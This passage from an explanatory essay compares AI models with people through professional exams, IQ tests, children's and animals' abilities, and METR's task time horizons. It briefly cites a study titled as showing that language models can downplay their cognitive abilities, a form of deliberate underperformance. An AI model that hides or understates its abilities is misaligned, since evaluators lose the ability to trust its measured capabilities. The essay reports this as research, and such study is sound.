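Contamination does not explain every high mark. When Nguyen and colleagues tested their models, the 2025 Vietnamese exams had been public for over a year, but the 2026 exams had come out only in June 2026. If the models had relied on memorised answers, they should have done worse on the 2026 exams. After adjusting for how much harder those exams were for people, Nguyen and colleagues found no clear drop across ten subjects. They treat this as a failure to detect contamination, not as proof that there was none.

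Even a model that has never seen the questions has an advantage that human candidates lack. People take the bar exam closed-book, but Martínez argues that a model effectively takes it "open-book" because it has absorbed so much legal text. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on old questions can improve a model's mark more than its ability to do the job.

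Their most important argument is that professional exams mostly test knowledge of the subject and leave out practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard format. As with a doctorate, people who qualify have usually picked up those skills along the way, but a model may not have. There is a hint of this in the bar exam results. Among first-time candidates, GPT-4 was at the 79th percentile in multiple choice but the 42nd in writing, whereas Martínez expects people's marks on the two halves to be highly correlated. OpenAI also reported low percentiles on other writing exams, between the 8th and 22nd for AP English Literature and about the 54th for the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants.

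In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that models could pass exams with shallow reasoning, which poorly describes models that settle open problems in mathematics. Their warning about untested skills has proved much more accurate, as Epoch AI's tests of models on its own office work show.

### Whether people and models find the same questions hard

Researchers have begun to check the ability-difficulty model's assumption that questions have the same order of difficulty for everyone. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated 21 language models as a class of students, estimated each question's difficulty from their right and wrong answers, and compared it with the difficulty for real candidates. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam, about 0.3 for Cambridge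 English reading tests and for the verbal part of the SAT, and 0.39 for SAT mathematics.

If difficulties follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that for two random questions, the one that is harder for people is also harder for models about 54 percent of the time on the medical exam, 60 percent on the reading tests and 63 percent in mathematics. If difficulty for people and difficulty for models were unrelated, the figure would be 50 percent.

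The order of question difficulty for models is hard to measure when they find an exam easy. Of the medical questions in the hardest third for people, 70 percent were each solved by more than nine in ten of the models. Right and wrong answers cannot show which of those questions are harder for models, which lowers the correlation with human difficulty. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, partly avoided the problem by recording the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which varies even among questions it gets right. With this measure, the best of 13 models reached correlations of 0.33 on licensing exams for doctors and 0.39 on those for physician assistants, compared with 0.27 on both from right and wrong answers alone. So the agreement is a little better than the raw results suggest, but still weak.

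Results from other studies vary widely. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) found correlations of 0.32 to 0.56 for 18 models on an intermediate English reading test. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, however, certain models were more confident about the questions that children found harder. *RIDE* (2025) compared human ratings of 2,000 mathematics questions with the accuracy of 35 models and found a correlation of −0.52, meaning that accuracy tended to fall as the ratings rose. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used results from thousands of models and found little or no correlation with most human measures, but those measures included school grade and question length, which are only rough guides to what people get wrong.

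*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that produced the highest figure. GPT-3.5's order of difficulty correlated with the human order at 0.87, which means the two orders agreed on about 84 percent of random pairs of questions. But the estimated difficulties were typically wrong by 1.9 points, on questions whose difficulties spanned 4 points. GPT-3.5's results could therefore show which questions were harder for people, but not how hard each question was.

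People's and models' marks agree even less on whole exams. Across 18 Vietnamese exams, the correlation between people's average marks and a model's marks ranged from −0.14 to 0.35 and was never statistically significant. People did worst on the 2025 mathematics exam, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks. The models' marks were much more closely correlated with each other, at 0.86 between Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.5. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that their sample was large enough, but a sample of 18 exams that can detect a correlation of 0.86 could easily miss one of 0.3.

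Measurement invariance can fail even when only models are compared. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that translation significantly changed the difficulty of 48 percent of the questions tested in one mathematics benchmark and 32 percent of those tested in MMLU. The average change was equivalent to about 22 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer. A model's percentile on an English exam may therefore not carry over to a faithful translation.

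Defenders of exams can still point out that most of these correlations are positive, and that models seldom fail questions people find easy. Li and colleagues looked at the third of questions that people found easiest on each of their four exams, and most of the models failed no more than 1.3 percent of them. A model with a high mark on such an exam is therefore unlikely to fail its simplest questions, which is useful to know when the work resembles the exam. But the mark doesn't provide the same assurance about other kinds of tasks, such as building the chess page.

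### IQ scores for chatbots

IQ tests are an extreme case among human exams because their questions have almost no practical value. A bar exam tests law that lawyers use, but people rarely need to work out which shape comes next in a pattern. Psychologists ask these questions because the answers help them estimate general intelligence (g), so a chatbot's IQ score means very little if it does not predict the chatbot's other abilities.

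Sühr and colleagues use a standard formula for how a test question relates to the ability behind it:

X = α + λ · ability + ε

Here X is the score on the question, α sets how easy the question is, λ is how strongly the score depends on the ability, and ε is random error. Test designers estimate α and λ from people's answers. A model that has trained on thousands of similar puzzles may have a much higher α. If it recalls the solution, λ could be close to zero, because its score would no longer depend on the ability. Many IQ tests ask people to repeat a list of digits, which works as a test because human short-term memory is limited. A chatbot can copy the list from the conversation, so its result doesn't measure how well it reasons.

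High scores on tests of this kind are not new. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* (2023) describes work by Taylor Webb and colleagues in which GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy. Murati later called the same model "maybe toddler-level". These descriptions cannot both be right about general intelligence, but GPT-3 could well have been better than the students at those analogies and worse than a small child at something else.

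An IQ score of 160 means that a person did better than all but about one in 30,000 people, but publishers usually set the scale by testing only a few thousand. A claim that a chatbot has an IQ of 160 therefore relies on extrapolating beyond the range of the people tested.

Researchers could give AI models' IQ scores meaning by checking whether models with higher scores also do better at other work, and by how much, as psychologists did for people. Sühr and colleagues would rather build new tests for AI from the start, since nobody knows whether models differ from one another in the same abilities that people do.

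## Comparisons with children and animals

IQ began as a comparison between children of different ages. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published their first test in Paris in 1905, and in 1908 they grouped the questions by the age at which most children could answer them. The questions ranged from easy ones such as pointing to one's nose to hard ones such as defining abstract words. A child's mental age was the age at which the average child did equally well. Psychologists later divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who did as well as the average nine-year-old had an IQ of 150. Modern IQ tests no longer use that ratio, but people still give AI systems a mental age, as Aschenbrenner does in his chart from preschooler to high-schooler.

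### Why a mental age needs a fixed order

A mental age is informative because children acquire abilities in roughly the same order. Someone who hears that a child has a mental age of seven can assume that the child can count, knows that a ball in a closed box still exists, and has not yet learned algebra.

A child and a machine can have the same mental age on a test even if there is no question that both can answer. For example, a simplified test might have five questions for each age from 3 to 12. Everyone starts with a mental age of 2, and each correct answer adds a fifth of a year. A child who answers all the questions for ages 3 to 7 and none of the later ones has 25 correct answers and a mental age of 7. A machine that fails all of those and answers every question for ages 8 to 12 also has 25 correct answers and a mental age of 7.

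Language models resemble that machine more than the child. GPT-2 could write a half-coherent paragraph when it could barely count to five, whereas most children learn to write paragraphs years after they can count to five. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) systematically studied this in 230 models that process both images and text, the newest from early 2025. Their test, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on 12 abilities, arranged by the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of development. The table shows the percentage of questions that people and two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's QVQ-72B-Preview, answered correctly for four of the abilities.

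| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | QVQ-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Early | 88 | 53 | 53 |
| Working out what someone else can see | Middle | 92 | 43 | 83 |
| Understanding what others want | Late | 82 | 85 | 31 |
| Using tools | Late | 92 | 97 | 95 |
| Overall score on all 12 abilities | | 87 | 69 | 68 |

Across all the models, Li and colleagues found higher scores on abilities that children acquire late than on those they acquire early. Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped less with most of the early ones. Larger models were worse than smaller ones at working out what someone else can see.

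The two models in the table also differ from each other, even though their overall scores are almost equal and would give them about the same mental age. GPT-4o was good at understanding what others want and poor at working out what they can see, and QVQ was the reverse. Models therefore do not seem to develop abilities in a common order of their own, so rearranging the scale's questions would not repair it.

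### Models and three-year-olds

*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024) gave the same questions to 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models, the best of which was OpenAI's o1. The questions use pictures of toys and household objects that change in one of five ways: colour, size, number, rotation or reflection. The test-taker identifies the kind of change, describes it exactly, then picks the picture that shows the same change in a different object.

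The models often identified the kind of change, and some were better than the children at spotting changes of colour and rotation. They did worse at describing the change and worse still at applying it to a new object, where guessing would get a third of the answers right. Children did well at all three steps. On changes of number and reflection, o1 did worse than the children. It often identified the rule but could not apply it, and giving a model the correct rule did not solve the problem.

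However, one of KiVA's results supports a common scale. The questions o1 got wrong tended to be those on which children made more errors and adults took longer. The model's errors matched human difficulty more closely here than on most of the professional and school exams.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that newer models still had trouble with simple pictures. Its test has 388 questions of 22 types, such as following a tangled line to its end or finding two identical shapes. Adults with university degrees averaged 94 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 50 percent, GPT-5.2 scored 34 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14 percent. The adults always counted the blocks in a drawing of a pile correctly, while the best model did so about one time in five.

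The researchers also gave a 20-question version to 20 children at each of four ages: 3, 6, 10 and 12. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so any age equivalent for the model is only rough. The full test leaves little doubt about the gap between the models and adults.

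Google reported that the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 92 percent on GPQA Diamond. That winter, one could have cited a respectable test for calling it either "PhD-level" or "worse than a six-year-old", and either label would have misled anyone who used it to judge the model's other abilities. BabyVision's results apply to the models of late 2025 and don't establish a permanent limit. Leading models have improved a great deal since, and the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggests that scores on such tests can rise quickly.

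### The animal ladder

People ranked animals long before they assigned children mental ages. Aristotle arranged living things in a *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, and well into the twentieth century psychologists compared fish, rats, monkeys and people as if they stood on successive rungs. William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized this practice in 1969. They argued that living species are the tips of separate branches and that none is an earlier stage of another. Cats did not descend from rats, for example (Dewey, 2007), so there is no reason to expect that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat.

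Unrelated animals can be ranked by weight, so descent alone does not settle whether a ranking is possible. But weight is a single quantity, and a ranking by intelligence has to combine many. If every species had passed through the same stages, that shared history would explain why their abilities came in the same order. Without it, researchers have to establish the order by experiment, and the results were discouraging. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who still wrote in 1965 of ascending the scale, found that turtles learned like rats in problems about places and like fish in problems about visual patterns.

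Some comparative psychologists resisted the criticism. Greenberg defends a modified ladder on which species occupy levels of increasing complexity, an idea he takes from T. C. Schneirla. Such levels could be useful in biology even though no living species is another's ancestor. They offer little help with AI systems, which have no place on the evolutionary tree and whose training differs from anything in an animal's life. (The writer Kevin Kelly uses the variety of animal minds in a broader argument against superintelligence.)

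### LeCun's cat and rat

The best-known animal comparisons in AI come from Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying, "We can't even reproduce cat intelligence or rat intelligence." In July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he still said that no machine could do what a ten-year-old or a house cat can.

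As rankings, these remarks repeat the mistake of the ladder, since AI systems can do things that cats cannot, such as write an email. But LeCun's claim is more specific. He credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some reasoning and an ability to plan, as Mind Matters reports. A cat about to jump onto a crowded shelf has to predict where it will land and what will fall off. LeCun considers such prediction essential because an agent cannot be reliable unless it can predict the consequences of its actions before it takes them, according to Gamble's *AI for the Real World*. Predicting the next word works well because text consists of separate symbols, but the physical world does not. On this view, a system's fluent language misleads people about its other abilities. LeCun told an audience at Brown in April that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart",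 according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

LeCun's evidence is that nobody has built a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere. That is a fair point, though a domestic robot also needs cheap, durable hands, and making those is a separate problem from understanding. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because he reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that builds the kind of system he recommends.

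Experiments with the Animal-AI environment test part of his claim. In this simulated arena, researchers recreate tasks from animal laboratories using walls, ramps, boxes and coloured spheres that serve as food. In one task, food rolls behind a barrier and the player has to remember that it is there. Developers who entered a 2019 competition knew which objects could appear but had not seen the tasks. Most trained their agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

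Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, turned 40 of the tasks into an online game and compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the agents. The children earned an average of 61 percent of the available points and the agents 34 percent. The children had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions and poorer visibility on a web page. The two groups did about equally well at the two simplest levels, where they only had to reach food in the open or choose between visible rewards. The children were clearly better at the other eight, although both groups did badly on tasks that required tools. The agents' scores also changed when the researchers recoloured the walls and floor, which suggests that the agents relied on superficial cues.

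These agents were not language models, but *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) put language models of the time in control of the same simulated body. Children again did better at every level, and the language models never outperformed the ten best agents from the competition.

The clearest recent evidence against LeCun comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore to work out the goal and the rules. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and used them to keep track of the situation and plan its moves.

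The claim that such models cannot form a picture of an unfamiliar world and plan within it is therefore no longer plausible. The physical part of LeCun's claim still stands, because a turn-based game has discrete pieces, and he would expect the models to handle such a world. The Daily Observer's *Beyond ChatGPT* (2026) states his position well when it calls current systems less capable than a laboratory rat "in one important respect".

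### Passing on culture and discovering causes

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, who helped to create KiVA, and her colleagues regard language models as a cultural technology, like writing or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out. Children imitate too, but they also discover how things work by acting on them. In a classic experiment, a child places blocks on a box that lights up for some of them and works out which ones make it light up. The child cannot have learned the answer from anyone, because the experimenters have just made up the rule.

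Another of the group's examples involves drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler is more closely associated with drawing than a teapot is, so someone who relies on association would choose the ruler. Someone who thinks about causes would choose the teapot, because they could trace its round base.

Transmission is hard to separate from discovery, though. People also solve new problems by recombining what others have taught them, and a system that does this well enough can discover something nobody knew, such as the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. The description also fits models less well when they go on to learn from trial and error than when they only learn to predict text. GPT-6 Astra's results in the ARC-AGI-3 games look much like the child's with the box, since both have to find the rule by experimenting.

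Gopnik's distinction still identifies a real weakness. Mathematical proofs require no experiments, and the games respond to every move immediately and without noise. Gopnik's idea of discovery includes choosing the experiment that would settle a question, and the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this poorly. But few three-year-olds could design a machine-learning experiment either, so this weakness is not evidence that the agents rank below children in general.

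### When the test is at fault

All these comparisons depend on inferring what a subject can do from what it did. Psychologists call the ability "competence" and the behaviour in a particular test "performance". A subject can fail a test despite having the ability it is meant to measure, or pass without having it.

Infants can fail a test for a reason unrelated to what it is meant to measure. In the classic example, Piaget saw that babies younger than about eight months did not search for a toy once he had covered it, and he concluded that they did not know it still existed. But searching also requires a baby to plan and control a reach. Later researchers measured how long babies looked at seemingly impossible events, which requires no reaching, and found signs that babies of three to four months know hidden objects still exist.

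Researchers can also overestimate people. Voudouris and colleagues point out that psychologists seldom check whether humans can do the "simple" tasks they set for animals. Children do not reliably think of bending a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten, and adults sometimes avoid a trap that could not catch anything. In the Animal-AI study, the average child scored below the average pass mark. Without the children's results, a reader might have taken every failure by an agent as proof that it lacked an ability all humans have.

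The wording of a question can hide a model's ability. Accuracy on CoreCognition rose by more than 6 percent when Li and colleagues described the relevant concept before asking the question, so some of the earlier failures were not due to missing knowledge. To test whether models might see the answer to a visual puzzle but be unable to put it into words, Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their questions so that image-generating models could draw the answer. The best model got 18 percent right, and none solved a maze. These scores are not directly comparable with those from the main test, which used different models and questions, but drawing the answers clearly did not make the puzzles easy for the models.

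Passing a test can be equally misleading, because a model may have memorised the usual answer without understanding the concept. Li and colleagues checked for this by altering the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the opposite answer became correct. A model that understands the concept should get both versions right, but many models, including GPT-4o, did much better on the originals.

The dispute over false-belief tests involves both kinds of error. In the standard test, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, someone else moves it, and the child has to say where the character will look. Most children younger than about four name the object's real location, while older ones understand that the character will look in the wrong place. Language models' early scores rose quickly. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites a study in which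 two early versions of GPT-3 solved 10 percent of such tasks, GPT-3.5 35 percent and GPT-4 90 percent. The study suggested that theory of mind, the ability to track other people's beliefs, had emerged as a by-product of better language skills.

Michal Kosinski's prominent study of this kind included control questions to exclude simple tricks. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) call for further tests. They think models should face the same series of tests that researchers have used for decades with animals and children to rule out explanations such as learned association. They mention Morgan's Canon, the rule that one should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain what it did. They add that this rule may lack justification, but that overlooking explanations based on association is also a problem.

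*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* shows the value of such follow-up tests. It compared models from the GPT and LLaMA2 families with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but had trouble with faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without realising it. LLaMA2 outperformed people only on faux pas. Taken at face value, these results would mean that LLaMA2 had a social skill that GPT-4 lacked.

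Follow-up tests that varied how likely the speaker was to know the awkward fact reversed that conclusion. LLaMA2 appeared to assume the speaker didn't know it, however likely it was that they did, and this assumption is correct in every genuine faux pas. GPT-4 had scored lower because it was too cautious to commit to an answer, even though it could work out what the speaker probably knew.

Careful comparisons can establish that a model has a particular ability. They can also make its absence likely, if the model keeps failing after researchers have removed the other plausible obstacles, as o1 did in KiVA when it identified the rule but could not apply it. But a model that passes a test can't be assigned the age of the children who pass it. A child who passes a false-belief test is probably at least four, and one can guess a good deal about what else that child can do. A model that passes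 with every control in place can track a false belief, but researchers still have to test its other abilities separately, such as whether it can follow a line through a maze.

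## The time a task takes a human expert

The evaluation organisation METR compares AI systems with people by measuring how long people take to complete tasks. A system's time horizon is the human completion time of the tasks that METR predicts it will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. The result is in minutes or hours because the time horizon uses people only to measure how hard the tasks are, whereas a mental age or an exam percentile compares a system with a particular group of people.

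### How METR calculates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four file names is a shell script (a file of commands). Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour, and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster takes eight hours. A computer program scores every answer, so each task needs an exact criterion of success.

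METR then times skilled people as they attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which for two times is the square root of their product. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. If nobody tried a task or nobody finished it, an expert or researcher estimates its length.

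Next, the model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve is the ability-difficulty model with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. In a March 2026 note, METR writes it in a form equivalent to

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50 percent horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

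The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the odds equal (h/t) raised to the power β. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1, and h/t is 10/2, or 5. So 5 to the power β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.86. A 40-hour task is four times as long as the 10-hour horizon, so the odds against success are 4 to the power 0.86, or about 3.3 to 1, and the predicted chance of success is about 23 percent.

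The curve is symmetrical, so those two horizons imply that the model would succeed 20 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert 50 hours. Its actual results on very long tasks may not follow the curve.

### Results from March 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 leading models released since 2019. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best at the time, had a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Their 80 percent horizons were roughly five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If the trend continued, models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

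METR (2026) revised the test in January with a larger suite of about 230 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The new values were generally within the old confidence intervals. But the suite still had few long tasks, and none over 30 hours. By February METR was calling the suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the leading models were close to the limit of what it could measure.

Time horizon estimates become very imprecise when a model can solve most of the longest tasks in the test suite. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR, where she works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 software tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos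 Preview in May, it warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold per year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time. The working week is best read as a rough figure, since the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was twelve times the lower end.

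The update also tested judgement on tasks relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

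The first result would be stronger with a human comparison, because most software engineers might also fail to design an evaluation METR would want to use. The second result does compare models with people. Both results are consistent with the poor judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in research agents.

Training may explain much of the gap. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a program can check the answer. The tasks behind the time horizon have to be checkable in the same way, so the method tends to measure models on the kind of work for which developers can most easily train them. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, writes in a January 2026 note for METR that any task a program can grade could also serve as training material. A benchmark would therefore have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid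 overestimating real-world performance, he argues.

### What a horizon does not mean

Kwa wrote his note because he kept seeing people misread the measure. A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert 10 hours, but many people think it means that a model can work alone for 10 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Completing many short tasks also doesn't give a model a long horizon. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up.

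A model with a 10-hour horizon can still fail many shorter tasks. In the worked example, it would fail about 35 percent of five-hour tasks. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 percent or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. The formula predicts that rate only for tasks of six or seven minutes, and that prediction comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones, to measure a 99 percent horizon properly.

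The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who knew which tasks were in the first group could delegate them with some confidence, but the horizon alone does not identify them.

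Task length also doesn't account for what experienced employees know about their work. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they come to each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues used real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A problem that takes a contractor 10 hours might take a maintainer 33 minutes to two hours. The model's results on these problems matched its horizon only when Kwa and colleagues measured length by the contractors' times.

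Cotra doubts that the time a person needs works at all as a measure for tasks of several weeks. Fixing a single bug is hard to divide, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project usually divides into parts that different people can build at the same time, so it may be closer to a collection of shorter tasks. If so, models that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly could itself take two months. One of her colleagues suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, since extra people can't shorten a task that has to be done in sequence.

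### How far a single value can move

METR's published intervals mainly reflect which tasks happen to be in the suite. The March note also examines the choice of curve and the noise in human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to study the human times further. The table shows how much these factors change the 50 percent horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50 percent horizon |
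|---|---|
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35 percent for recent models |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Down 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but generally a change of 5 to 10 percent for other models |
| Correcting for noise in human times | Down about 30 percent for leading models, though anything from 0 to 60 percent is plausible |
| Counting people's failed attempts | Up 28 to 47 percent |
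| A systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between testers | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 |

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. In the worked example, the formula gives the model a 99.6 percent chance of success on a one-minute task, so even a few failures on such tasks make the curve fit much worse. Fitting then flattens the curve, which raises the predictions for long tasks. To show the effect, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80 percent horizon almost doubled.

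Opus 4.6's time horizon is shorter on unpublished tasks almost entirely because the model scored highly on a handful of published machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR considers the scores legitimate. But if so few tasks can change a horizon by nearly five hours, small differences between models mean little. Kwa says there is little point in caring whether a new model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best.

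Noise in the human times tends to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. Tasks whose times are too high are more likely to end up among the longest in the suite, so a model that completes them seems to have done longer work than it has. According to METR, about 80 percent of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of the estimates are within a factor of four. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that experts set the lengths of 29 percent of the tasks, and Kwa says these include most of the longer ones.

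Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If one person finishes in three hours and another gives up after six, METR records the task as taking three hours, although the second attempt suggests it can take much longer. Kwa's reason for leaving them out is that people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

People fail many of the tasks. In HCAST, the main source of the longer tasks, 286 of their 558 timed attempts succeeded. If METR scored its testers as it scores models, they would also have a finite horizon, probably well below the longest task any of them completed. METR bases task lengths only on people who succeeded, but it counts all of a model's failures in the model's score. A model with a 10-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing tasks that a typical professional might not finish at all, so it isn't equivalent to that professional working for 10 hours.

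### Whether human time works as a common scale

The time a task takes a human expert is measured on a ratio scale, unlike school stages and IQ points. But a model whose time horizon has doubled is not necessarily twice as capable, and each doubling of task time may not add the same amount of difficulty.

METR assumes that difficulty for models rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead let the data determine the curve, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's straight line did.

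Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that no measure of AI has equal intervals, so there is no suitable scale for claims that AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall. On this view, METR's chart shows exponential growth in the time tasks take humans, but doesn't show how fast ability is growing. That is a fair limit on the claim, though an employer might care more about the length of tasks than about abstract ability.

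Differences between kinds of work are a bigger problem for a common scale. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but those for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 10-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of 6 to 15 minutes in visual computer use. Kwa attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception. He adds that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

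These differences don't simply reflect what people find hard, because the human times already account for that. The model has very different chances of completing a 10-hour software task and a 10-hour task of clicking and dragging, even though both take a skilled person equally long. This is jaggedness in the sense used here, and no single horizon can express both chances. METR itself expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

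Human time can fail to predict models' success within software too. SWE-Lancer is a set of paid software jobs, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes an engineer. But OpenAI found no correlation between price and models' success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

Two systems that succeeded at least half the time on tasks of any length would both have infinite horizons, so they would tie even if one were far more reliable. Kwa mentions an argument that AGI would have an infinite horizon, which implies that horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. He thinks even a three-year horizon would be ambiguous. It might mean that the system could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who gets none, and METR's tasks at the time couldn't settle which because they involved no conversation with people.

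### The case for the slope

METR's defenders reply that the growth rate matters more than any model's horizon and is much better established. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. If the horizons were ten times too long, models would reach a given horizon 3.3 doublings later than estimated. That delay is just under two years if horizons double every seven months, and one year if they double every 3.6 months.

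Errors that grow with the length of the task affect the slope, but only a little over a long period. Kwa puts the range of task lengths at roughly a factor of 10,000, and a horizon that grows by that much doubles about 13.3 times. If the longest tasks really took half as long as METR thought, the horizon would have doubled about 12.3 times, and the doubling time would be only 8 percent longer. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, including those that changed the horizons a great deal. He could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time more.

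The slope over a short period is less secure. For example, a horizon that seems to grow eightfold has doubled three times. If the longest tasks were half as long, it would have doubled only twice, and the doubling time would be 50 percent longer. Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham raised this concern about the apparent acceleration in 2025, because the times for most of the long tasks were estimates. The doubling time of 3.6 months deserves similar caution.

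Even so, progress has probably accelerated somewhat. In early 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is about twice that. The original trend fit the years up to 2025 well but was too slow for 2026.

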